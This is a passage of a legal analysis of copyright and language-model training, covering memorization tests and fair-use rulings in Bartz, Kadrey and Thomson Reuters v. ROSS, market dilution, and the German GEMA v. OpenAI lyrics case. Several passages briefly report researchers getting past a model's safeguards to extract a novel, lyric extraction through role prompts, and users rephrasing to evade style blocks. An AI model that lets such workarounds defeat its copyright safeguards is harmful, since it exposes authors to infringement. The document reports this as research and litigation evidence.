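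Extracting a passage from a model doesn't reveal which copy the developer used. Deletion experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues in 2025 showed that a model can learn a passage from near-duplicates.

A failed extraction proves much less, because it concerns only the prompts and number of attempts tested. If 100 attempts all fail, the chance of reproducing the passage could still be as high as about 3% per attempt, at 95% confidence. If the chance were one in a thousand, all 100 attempts would fail about 90% of the time. The same passage may also be much more likely to appear with another prompt or after fine-tuning, as the experiments with GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B suggest. Commercial systems usually don't provide the probabilities that researchers would need to calculate the chance of reproduction directly.

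This makes it hard to prove that suppression in training has worked, since the evidence is usually a failed extraction attempt. The main evidence for Apertus, for example, is that it copied planted books no more than unseen ones. Hernández-Cano and colleagues included the planted books only in the first 12 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. The model may have forgotten some of the books' wording during the last 3 trillion, as happened with the texts that Wei and colleagues planted early in training. If so, the goldfish loss doesn't fully explain the result.

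A stronger test would be to fine-tune Apertus on other public-domain novels and check whether it then reproduced the planted passages. If it didn't, that would be much better evidence that the weights never contained the wording, or no longer did. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this on a model trained with the goldfish loss. Apertus would suit this test because its weights are public and its developers know how often each planted passage appeared in the training data.

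## Fair use when the product reproduces nothing

In the United States, a developer needs fair use to excuse its training copies even if its model's answers never include a protected sentence. Long before language models, courts dealt with similar cases in which a company copied a work while making a product that didn't contain it. Lawyers call this intermediate copying.

### The precedents on intermediate copying

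In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a license. Accolade's engineers copied the code of Sega's games and converted it into readable form to learn how a game had to communicate with the console. They then wrote new games that contained almost none of Sega's code. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that an intermediate copy can infringe even if the final product does not. But it found fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the unprotected parts of the code and no other way to reach them.

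The same court went further in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix copied the software built into Sony's PlayStation to write a program that ran PlayStation games on a Macintosh. The finished program contained none of Sony's code, but it competed directly with the console. The court still found fair use and called the program "modestly transformative".

In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit held that it was fair use for Google to scan more than 20 million books, most without permission, so that people could search the text and see short snippets. In considering the amount taken, the court looked less at how much Google had copied than at how much the public could read in place of the book. After long effort, researchers working for the plaintiffs had recovered at most 16% of a book from snippets, in scattered fragments.

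One of the court's examples in that case is relevant to models that retain a work's content but are kept from reproducing its wording. A student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio finds the year in a snippet from a biography and no longer needs to buy or borrow the book. The author may have lost a sale but has no copyright claim over it, because the student took only a fact.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court found fair use even though the copied code appeared in the product. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code into Android, its phone operating system, so that programmers who knew Java could use their existing skills. The lines were 0.4% of the Java code at issue, and the Court held that Google had taken only what it needed for a new and transformative platform.

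All of these defendants could point to a purpose that differed from the original's, or to a practical need to copy. The Supreme Court made both matter more in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023). A magazine publisher had paid Andy Warhol's foundation $10,000 to print one of his portraits of Prince based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. The foundation argued that the portrait was transformative because it gave the photograph a new meaning. The Court replied that both pictures served the same purpose here, to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. If a commercial use has much the same purpose as the original, the first fair-use factor will probably count against it unless the user has some other justification for copying.

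Both sides in the AI cases can use *Warhol*, depending on how they describe the developer's purpose. A developer can say its purpose is to learn how language works, which differs from a novelist's purpose, while an author can say it is to sell a machine that writes fiction.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz* that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He accepted the developer's view of the training's purpose, reasoning that the model learned from books much as an aspiring writer does, to produce something different.

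The absence of infringing output was central to this reasoning. Alsup compared the filter between Claude and its users to the limits that kept Google's search tool from becoming a way to read books. He also judged the amount copied by what had reached the public, so Anthropic's copying of entire books did not count against it. He wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if users had seen infringing text, and that they could still bring one if that ever happened.

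Nobody tested the filter in court, however, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that it let copied text through. A few months later, Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though only after getting around its safeguards. *Bartz* therefore shows how one judge treats output that contains no copied text, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's output never contained any.

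The lack of copied text in the output also did not make Anthropic's pirated library fair use. Alsup treated acquiring and keeping the books as a separate use from training. He ruled that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was fair use, since the company destroyed each one and kept a digital replacement. He did not accept that defense for the millions of pirated copies, some of which the company kept even after deciding not to train on them. He also doubted that any company could justify downloading a pirated book that it could have bought, even if it used the copy only for training and deleted it immediately.

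After this part of the ruling, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. None of the methods for suppressing verbatim output would have reduced the settlement, because they all take effect after a developer has acquired the books.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against 13 authors whose books it had used to train Llama. He too found the training highly transformative. But he considered market harm the most important factor, and in assessing it he looked for evidence of what Llama could reproduce.

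Experts using prompts designed to make Llama regurgitate its training data could get no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of it. Chhabria concluded that this was too little to matter, since nobody would read 50 words instead of buying the book. He also rejected the claim that Meta had deprived the plaintiffs of license fees for training, reasoning that fair use would mean nothing if copyright owners could always count the fee for the disputed use as a loss.

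The usual extraction test requires a match of only about 37 words, so a model could meet the test on a plaintiff's book and still stay within the 50-word limit in Chhabria's finding. A court could reasonably conclude that such a short passage doesn't substitute for the book, while a researcher could reasonably conclude from the same output that the model memorized part of it.

The finding also covers only the books in the case. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost none of the lead plaintiff's novel but nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, so a suit by J. K. Rowling over the same model would have produced a very different record. Writers of less famous books are therefore most likely to face a finding that the model reproduces nothing of theirs, whether or not the developer did anything to suppress reproduction.

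Chhabria treated the pirated copies differently from Alsup. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria considered the downloading together with the training it served. He thought the source of the copies was relevant but did not change the result. He left for later a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

He also warned against reading his decision as general permission to train. He wrote that the authors had made the wrong arguments and had not gathered evidence for the right one, which in his view was market dilution.

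### What ROSS copied

*Bartz* and *Kadrey* are trial court rulings, which do not bind other judges. The first federal appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled against the developer, in a case about a product that reproduced almost nothing.

The startup ROSS Intelligence competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarizes. The opinions are in the public domain, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. ROSS built a search engine that took a question in plain English and returned relevant passages from about ten million opinions. Its users received only the text of the opinions, because the search engine was not generative AI and wrote nothing of its own.

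To train the search engine, ROSS needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. It hired LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labeled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The drafters based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one to which Westlaw had linked the headnote. The search engine was thus learning which passages answer which questions from the work of Westlaw's editors.

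Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a Delaware trial court, left most of the case for a jury in 2023. He changed his mind before the trial, and his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) rejects ROSS's fair-use defense.

Bibas found infringement for far fewer headnotes than the drafters had used. An expert for ROSS had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording was close to a memo question but differed significantly from the opinion. Bibas compared the texts himself and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of those headnotes. He felt qualified to judge the similarity because he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes," as quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*.

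### The Third Circuit's ruling

ROSS appealed to the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and the judges heard argument in June 2026. According to the Third Circuit's transcript (2026), ROSS's lawyer began by asking them to reverse under *ASTM v. UpCodes*, the court's April decision in a dispute over building standards. But much of the questioning was about whether ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw, according to Ritti and Whitford's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (2026).

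On September 29 the court affirmed Bibas's ruling. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", despite ROSS's attempt to present it as one about the future of legal AI.

The court rejected ROSS's first argument, that nobody could own the headnotes because they stayed so close to the opinions. An editor must choose which legal point to cover and which facts to include, then describe the point accurately in a note that makes sense by itself. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that these decisions show the "minimal 'creative spark'" that copyright requires. None of the 2,243 headnotes repeated an opinion word for word, so the court did not decide whether one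 that did would qualify.

ROSS argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's because its output reproduced no headnotes. Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas ROSS had used them only in training. The court accepted that this intermediate step "arguably presents a slight degree of difference", but it found the use "minimally transformative" at best because ROSS had trained its program for a legal research platform, and headnotes also serve legal research. It distinguished Google Books because Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while ROSS hoped that its customers would leave Westlaw.

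That left the other justification that *Warhol* allows, a need to copy. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court distinguished the software cases, in which Accolade had to copy Sega's code to reach its unprotected parts. ROSS already had ten million opinions that anyone may copy, and its contractors could have written questions from those. The contractors used headnotes because it was easier, and the court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Necessity is also the best way to reconcile the ruling with *Connectix*, since Connectix's program competed with the PlayStation just as ROSS's competed with Westlaw.

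The second factor, the nature of the work, slightly favored ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual.

On the third factor, ROSS pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That is about 22,000, ten times the 2,243 in the ruling, so it presumably includes others that Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of copying.) According to Brinsa, the court considered the percentage irrelevant because each headnote was a complete work and ROSS, without a transformative purpose, didn't need to take any.

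This is the clearest disagreement over how much it matters that a product's output reproduces nothing. Bibas had ruled against ROSS overall but found that the third fair use factor favored it because the public never saw a headnote. The same reasoning had helped Google in 2015. The appeals court instead asked whether ROSS had needed the material, and the answer doesn't depend on what the product shows its users.

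ROSS also lost on the question of harm to the market for the original. It had run advertisements comparing itself to Westlaw and set its prices "in line with" Westlaw's, and some law firms had switched. ROSS could take Westlaw's customers without showing its users a single headnote. It argued that its product would widen access to the law, but its defense still failed.

The court also described how ROSS had tried to gain access to Westlaw, which does not sell access to competitors for this purpose. In one attempt, ROSS used the credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. In another, an employee posed as a lawyer working alone. The court wrote that this conduct counted against ROSS if good faith still matters to fair use. As with Anthropic's pirated library, the problem was how the company obtained its material, so nothing about the output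 could fix it.

### How far the ruling reaches

Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately. Courts outside the Third Circuit, including those in California and New York that hear many of these suits, do not have to follow the ruling.

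Advocates on both sides treated the Third Circuit's decision as important. Kevin Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, presents the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The court's treatment of purpose supports the claim that these defendants should worry. Developers have often presented training as a technical process with its own purpose, but the Third Circuit considered the purpose of the resulting product. If another court does the same with a chatbot that writes news summaries or short stories, the developer will have to explain how the chatbot's purpose differs from that of the journalism or fiction in its training data.

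The Authors Alliance, which supports authors who want their work to reach a wide public, thinks the case was wrongly decided. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's approach to fair use and to merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. The merger objection is serious here because a headnote has to state a rule of law briefly and accurately, usually in language close to the court's, which leaves few choices of wording. The objection would be much weaker for a novel, so a higher court could accept it without affecting novelists' claims against AI companies.

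Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, had already criticized the trial court on a point that bears more directly on chatbots. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, wrote that Judge Bibas separated the case from generative AI without explaining the difference. Sag also faulted him for ignoring similar precedents, such as those on plagiarism detection. In one of these, *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), an appeals court allowed the company behind Turnitin to store complete student essays so that its software could compare new essays with them. Like ROSS, which copied headnotes, Turnitin copied whole works for profit and did not publish them. But checking essays for plagiarism does not compete with the essays, and a company cannot check for copying without something to compare against. Turnitin had a better case than ROSS on both points, so the two results are compatible.

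The court's stated limit oddly favors the products most likely to infringe, since a chatbot might reproduce a headnote and a search engine that returns only public-domain text cannot. If generating no text didn't help ROSS, there is no obvious reason a company should be better off merely because its model does generate text. Such a company's better argument is that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of which don't compete with any particular book. That argument would be weakest for a narrow product, such as a tutoring service trained on one publisher's textbooks.

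The ruling may not be final. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that ROSS, which shut down its platform in 2021, said soon after the decision that it intended to go to the Supreme Court. It went to the Third Circuit first, asking on October 7 for its deadline to request a rehearing by the full court to be extended to November 3, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). ROSS has since filed that request, complaining that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The request appeared to be still pending in early December 2026.

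### What the Copyright Office said about safeguards

In its May 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office considered safeguards directly, which the courts had little occasion to do. It described filters that block certain prompts or outputs, hidden instructions on what a model should refuse, and training techniques that make infringing output less likely.

The Office gave these safeguards the most weight under the third factor. Following the reasoning of the Google Books case, it thought copying whole works would count less against a developer that effectively limited the model's ability to output protected material. A filter that blocks only exact matches may not be effective enough to qualify.

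The Office did not accept that preventing verbatim output makes training "non-expressive". It reasoned that a language model learns how authors choose and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". A developer that suppresses verbatim output stops the model from repeating a particular author's choices, but may still have copied the book for its prose. The Office's reasoning seems right for a model trained on novels to write well, but it fits less well when a developer trains on a medical textbook for its facts.

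The Office placed uses on a spectrum. Noncommercial research that does not let users reproduce parts of the works is likely to be fair. Copying expressive works from pirate sites to generate unrestricted content that competes with them, when licenses are reasonably available, is unlikely to be fair. A company can move some way toward fair use by suppressing verbatim output, but where it got the books, what it sells and whether it could have bought a license still matter. The Office's views do not bind courts, and the decisions in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* came weeks later.

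### Which factors suppression improves

The table shows which side each factor favored in the three decisions. The *Bartz* column covers only the copies used for training.

| Factor | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | ROSS, slightly |
| Amount taken | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
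| Effect on the market | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |

The nature of the work is the only fair use factor on which the copier's result was the opposite of the case's outcome. Suppressing verbatim output cannot affect this factor, because a novel is just as creative whether or not a model can reproduce it.

Suppression helps most with the amount taken, at least in courts that follow the Google Books approach and ask how much of the work reaches the public. It also removes one kind of market harm, because nobody can read a chatbot's answer in place of a book if the answer contains none of the book's text. It doesn't remove the harm from a competing product, which was enough to defeat ROSS's fair use defense, and it doesn't settle whether lost license fees and market dilution should count as market harm.

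Suppressing verbatim output bears on purpose mainly as evidence, because it doesn't change what the finished product is for. A developer that says it wants facts and general patterns from books is more believable if it has tried to stop its model from learning the wording. The goldfish loss supports that claim better than an output filter because it changes what the model is trained to learn. No court has yet drawn that distinction, and in *Bartz* a filter was enough.

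An author could use the Third Circuit's question about necessity to turn this evidence against a developer. If a company wants only the facts in a copyrighted book, the author can ask why it did not get them from a source that is free to use, as ROSS could have done with the opinions. Apertus is a capable model trained without sites that had opted out, so a company can do without many of the works that others use. But the larger version did clearly worse on factual knowledge than the Llama model of the same size. The missing text may explain some of that gap, and a developer would argue that it had to copy that text.

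## Market harm without copied text

A novelist could lose money when a developer trains a model on their book without paying for permission, even if nobody can get a sentence of the book out of the model. The novelist receives no licensing fee, and people may use the model to write other novels that attract some of the same readers. Judges disagree about whether either loss counts under the fourth fair-use factor, the effect on the work's market.

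### Lost license fees

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* based their claim of market harm mainly on lost licensing fees. They said they were open to licensing their books for training, and that Meta could have paid for the books but took them for free.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument that lost licensing fees count as market harm, calling it circular. An author can charge for a use only if the law requires permission for it, which is what a fair-use case decides. Anyone who relies on fair use has not paid for that use, so if the unpaid fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favor the copyright owner. Chhabria therefore followed earlier appeals court decisions that ignore lost fees when the use is transformative, and he thought it irrelevant whether a market for training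 licenses existed.

That rule covers only transformative uses, which helps explain why the trial court in *ROSS* reached the opposite result. Judge Bibas did not consider ROSS's use transformative. He held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes him, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the two sides argued about this market again on appeal. Thomson Reuters pointed out that ROSS had paid another company for training material after failing to get a license. ROSS answered that nobody else had ever used headnotes for AI, so there was no market to harm.

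Copyright owners now reply that licensing is no longer hypothetical. In an October 2026 brief against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance cites deals between the New York Times and Amazon, between Getty Images and Perplexity, and between the large record companies and AI music developers. OpenAI itself has signed agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted publishers' lost licensing fees as market harm when Texaco photocopied journal articles for its scientists, partly because a clearinghouse already sold photocopying licenses. That decision binds the New York court hearing the case against OpenAI, but photocopying an article to read it is much less transformative than training a model.

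*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), filed in the same case in support of neither side, argues that the deals are weaker evidence than they seem. A developer may be paying for access to material it couldn't otherwise collect, which it might do even if training were plainly fair use. Or it may be paying to avoid a lawsuit, which it fears only because the law is unsettled. The deals therefore don't remove the circularity, but they make it harder for developers to claim that licensing is unworkable.

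For books, the evidence on that point is mixed. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, but only one publisher quoted a price, and Meta found that individual authors generally held the training rights, not publishers. It gave up on licensing after confirming that a pirate library contained most of the books it had been negotiating for. Chhabria expected publishers to start acquiring these rights from their authors if developers could no longer get the books for free.

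Suppressing verbatim output doesn't change whether a developer paid licensing fees, but it can still affect the outcome of a case, because a court that considers the training transformative may then disregard those fees.

### Market dilution

Chhabria thought the authors had missed a much better argument. People can use a language model to produce huge numbers of books quickly and cheaply, and these books compete with the ones in the training data even if they copy nothing from them. If a reader buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person, the human author loses a sale, and Chhabria counted this "indirect substitution" as a form of substitution.

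Courts had rarely needed to consider this kind of harm. A single novel that resembles another may take some of its sales, but usually too few to affect a fair-use ruling. Chhabria thought language models were different because one tool can generate millions of competing works.

He expected the damage to vary widely. Readers who want Agatha Christie or Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson will probably still buy them, but a lesser-known Johnson biography or a new crime writer could go unnoticed among AI-generated competitors. He thought news articles and gardening guides were especially vulnerable because their readers mainly want clear and accurate information.

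Some of this harm would occur even if developers used no copyrighted books, because a model trained on public-domain works could also write novels. Chhabria therefore compared the present market with one in which language models had been trained without copyrighted books, and counted only the additional competition. He expected the difference to be large, since the evidence showed that training on books makes models more creative and better at writing long texts. Meta had defended copying whole books by arguing that this produces better models. Chhabria accepted this argument under the third fair-use factor but noted that it hurt Meta under the fourth, because a better model is a stronger competitor.

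Meta also cited *Sega* and *Connectix*, the software cases on intermediate copying. Chhabria distinguished them because the new products gained nothing from the creative expression in the copied code, whereas a language model writes better for having learned from authors' word choices.

### What the authors in *Kadrey* failed to prove

The authors never mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for judgment. When Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost sales, they cited a few pages by one of their experts, who mentioned press reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Chhabria listed four questions that this left open:

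1. Can Llama write such books, or will it be able to soon?
2. Do those books compete with the plaintiffs' own, such as Sarah Silverman's memoir or Matthew Klam's short stories?
3. How many sales do they take, and is the number likely to grow?
4. How much greater is the threat than it would be if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books?

Meta had the burden of proof, but it offered expert evidence that releasing Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales, and the plaintiffs offered no data in reply. Chhabria refused to infer harm. The Second Circuit had done so without sales data in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), but that defendant let people download complete copies of the books for free. To find dilution, a court would have to assume that people would use Llama to write books, that readers would choose them over these plaintiffs' books, and that training on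 copyrighted work had made the difference.

Chhabria nevertheless wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission will be illegal in most cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) points out that this remark is dicta. It wasn't necessary to decide the case, so other judges are free to ignore it.

### The comparison with schoolchildren

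Two days earlier, in *Bartz*, Judge Alsup had rejected a similar argument. He compared it to complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to an explosion of competing works, and he did not think copyright was meant to prevent that sort of competition. Chhabria called the analogy inapt, because teaching a child to write doesn't create a tool that anyone can use to generate countless books.

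Alsup's comparison is right about the type of harm, because in both cases an author loses readers to new works that copy none of the author's wording. It is weaker on scale, which matters because courts consider under the fourth factor whether the effect on the market is substantial. It also leaves out that, unlike a child reading a library book, a developer makes many copies.

### Do readers prefer the machine's version?

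Some of the best evidence on Chhabria's questions comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025). They recruited 28 writers from leading US graduate creative writing programs and asked them to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

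The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, as ebooks and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They left out the original passages on which the writing tasks were based.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers judged only each other's work, and 516 college-educated general readers judged the same pairs. The table shows approximately how often readers chose the AI passage. The first row is calculated from the published odds ratios.

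| AI version | Closer to the author's style: experts | Closer to the author's style: general readers | Better written: experts | Better written: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 29% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | 74% | 80% | 58% | 70% |

Without fine-tuning, the experts clearly preferred the human writing, while general readers leaned towards the models' writing on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages on both questions. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so the averages combine very different tastes.

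The AI passages were also much cheaper. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the writers in the study would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning the raw text into a coherent novel.

Very little of this text was copied. The researchers found no verbatim passages from the fine-tuning data, and Rouge-L scores against the original passages were between 0.16 and 0.23. Unrelated passages scored about 0.18 in the goldfish experiments by Xu and colleagues, though on a different test. The low scores may partly reflect how few passages the models wrote. Liu and colleagues did find long copied passages when they generated 100 versions of each excerpt with a similarly fine-tuned GPT-4o. But preventing such copying would not have changed what the readers in this study preferred.

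The study does not show that authors will lose sales. Its human passages were imitations by other writers, so readers never compared a model's writing with Margaret Atwood's own. They judged short excerpts, not whole books, and did not know that a model had written some of them. Disclosure might change their preferences, although a low price could still attract buyers. However, the models date from 2024, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

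### Evidence on sales

There is less direct evidence on sales. Meta's expert found no effect, but only looked at the period shortly after Llama 3 came out. Most of the plaintiffs were famous writers, whom Chhabria expected to be relatively safe, so the result is weak evidence about the unknown authors who may have the most to lose. In *ROSS*, some law firms switched from Westlaw, but ROSS sold a direct replacement for one specific service.

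A fall in sales would not answer Chhabria's fourth question either, because a model trained without copyrighted books might have caused some of it. A more informative test would have readers compare novels from two models that differed only in whether they were trained on copyrighted books. Chakrabarty and colleagues came fairly close to this. Training on an author's books raised the share of experts who preferred the AI writing from about 27% to 58%. But the 27% is an average across three models, all of which had probably been trained on copyrighted books already, and the 58% covers fewer authors.

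### Why suppression may not reduce dilution

Developers want to prevent verbatim reproduction without making the model worse. A method that fully achieved this would not reduce dilution, because the model could still write competing books. In Chhabria's view, the harm comes from whatever extra ability the copyrighted books give the model, and developers train on the books to gain that ability.

Suppression could even increase market harm. With memorization sinks, for example, a developer could repeat valuable books during training so that the model learns more from each one, then delete the memorized wording. The output would also be easier to sell, since a publisher takes a legal risk with a manuscript that might contain a page of someone else's novel. And if suppression helps developers win on the other fair-use factors, they may train on more books.

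Preventing verbatim reproduction also mostly helps famous authors, whose books models memorize most thoroughly, rather than the lesser-known writers Judge Chhabria expected to suffer most from market dilution. A perfect method would remove a real threat to J. K. Rowling's sales but do almost nothing for a midlist novelist.

Some methods reduce dilution, but they give up part of what a model could learn from the books. In Vijayavallabh's proposal, a model trained only on licensed text writes every draft, so the output can compete only as well as licensed text allows. Other methods restrict what the model may write. Chhabria noted that a developer could configure a model not to produce book-length text. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest blocking imitations of individual authors, except for parody, but acknowledge that users can often get around such a block by rephrasing the request.

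### Competition from works that do not infringe

Copyright has never protected authors from competition by works that don't copy their expression. Anyone may write a country-house murder mystery in Agatha Christie's style and outsell her. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) argues that the dilution theory abandons this principle. It also says the theory conflicts with the Supreme Court's parody decision in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), which limited the fourth factor to harm from market substitution.

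Chakrabarty and colleagues answer that the principle protects people who compete without copying. A thousand novelists can read Barbara Cartland and write romances without needing a fair use defense, but a developer needs one because it copied her books, and the statute requires courts to consider how that use affects the market. The researchers cite the U.S. Copyright Office, which also thinks dilution should count, although it calls the theory "uncharted territory".

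This answer shows why a court may consider the harm, but not why it must. Fair-use law already disregards some losses that copying causes. A parody can destroy demand for a song, and a biographer can lose a sale because a Google Books snippet supplies a fact that nobody owns. Likewise, the reader of an AI-generated romance may take nothing the human author owns, since anyone may use a genre or style. Chhabria would reply that the model learned to write well from protected expression, whereas Google's search tool would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish. The disagreement is therefore about whether courts should consider what the model learned from or what its readers receive.

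Causation is also a problem, because removing any one of the millions of books in Anthropic's library would hardly have affected Claude's ability to write a novel. *Campbell* allows courts to ask what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did, which partly avoids this problem. But each author would then be relying on a harm that the copying of their own book did almost nothing to cause. In his brief, Sag makes the related objection that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms.

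Sag accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances. The clearest candidate seems to be a model fine-tuned on one novelist's complete works and sold to people who want more novels like them, because the copied books directly improve the competing product. Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly think that this kind of training should not be fair use, but that training a general-purpose model has a stronger claim to be.

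The New York Times and other news publishers are testing these arguments against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that several briefs attack the market dilution theory. The judge had not ruled on fair use when Rijo wrote in early November 2026. The publishers may have a better chance of proving dilution than the novelists in *Kadrey* did, since someone who gets the day's news from a chatbot has less reason to care who wrote it than a novel reader does.

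## Whether the trained model is itself a copy

The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* decided whether developers could copy books to build a model. If the finished model's weights also contain copies of books, the developer has a further legal problem for as long as the model exists. It copies the books again each time it installs the model on another server, and if it publishes the weights, it distributes the books to everyone who downloads them. Even if it trained the model in a country with permissive rules, it may also infringe in any other country where it stores or offers the model.

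How a developer prevents verbatim output matters more to whether the model is itself a copy than to any other legal question, because some methods leave memorized text in the weights. An output filter doesn't change the weights at all. Training a model to refuse does change them, but experiments on Llama 3.1 405B suggest that it mostly hides memorized text. A developer accused of keeping a copy in the weights needs a method that prevents the model from memorizing the wording or removes it afterward.

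### GEMA v. OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court ruled on whether a trained model is itself a copy on November 11, 2025, in a suit against OpenAI by GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany. The case concerned the lyrics of nine songs: "Atemlos", "36 Grad", "Bochum", "Männer", "Über den Wolken", "Junge", "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on all nine.

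GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions in German, such as what a song's lyrics were, who wrote them and how the chorus went. If necessary, they then asked for the first and second verses. They used GPT-4 and custom chatbots built on GPT-4o, with web search switched off. According to the published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), they had also set up the custom chatbots as experts that know all song lyrics and can reproduce them in full.

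The chatbots produced the lyrics with some changes. The prompts contained only the titles and the models couldn't search the web, so the text must have come from the weights. Telling a chatbot that it is an expert on lyrics may make it more likely to reproduce them, but doesn't supply the text.

Under German law, which follows an EU directive here, a reproduction must fix the work in a physical form from which people can perceive it, at least indirectly. The court found that the models did this, and that GEMA did not have to identify a separate block of data for each song. It held that a work broken up into parameters is still fixed if those parameters are in the model. Users could perceive the lyrics by asking for them. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same answer (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against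 OpenAI*). The court rejected this because, as the blog TechnoLlama explains, it was enough that someone with suitable tools could make the work perceptible again with some probability.

OpenAI also relied on the EU's text-and-data-mining exception, which allows people to copy works for automated analysis under set conditions. The court held that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes when turning web pages into a training dataset, because those copies prepare for the analysis. It held that the exception does not cover lyrics stored in the model, because storing them goes beyond preparation. The judges thought the wording made this so clear that they did not need to consult the EU Court of Justice.

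GEMA had also reserved its rights against data mining. OpenAI replied that its datasets complied with robots.txt, the file in which website owners list what crawlers should not access. According to the think tank Open Future, this dispute became irrelevant once the court found copies in the model.

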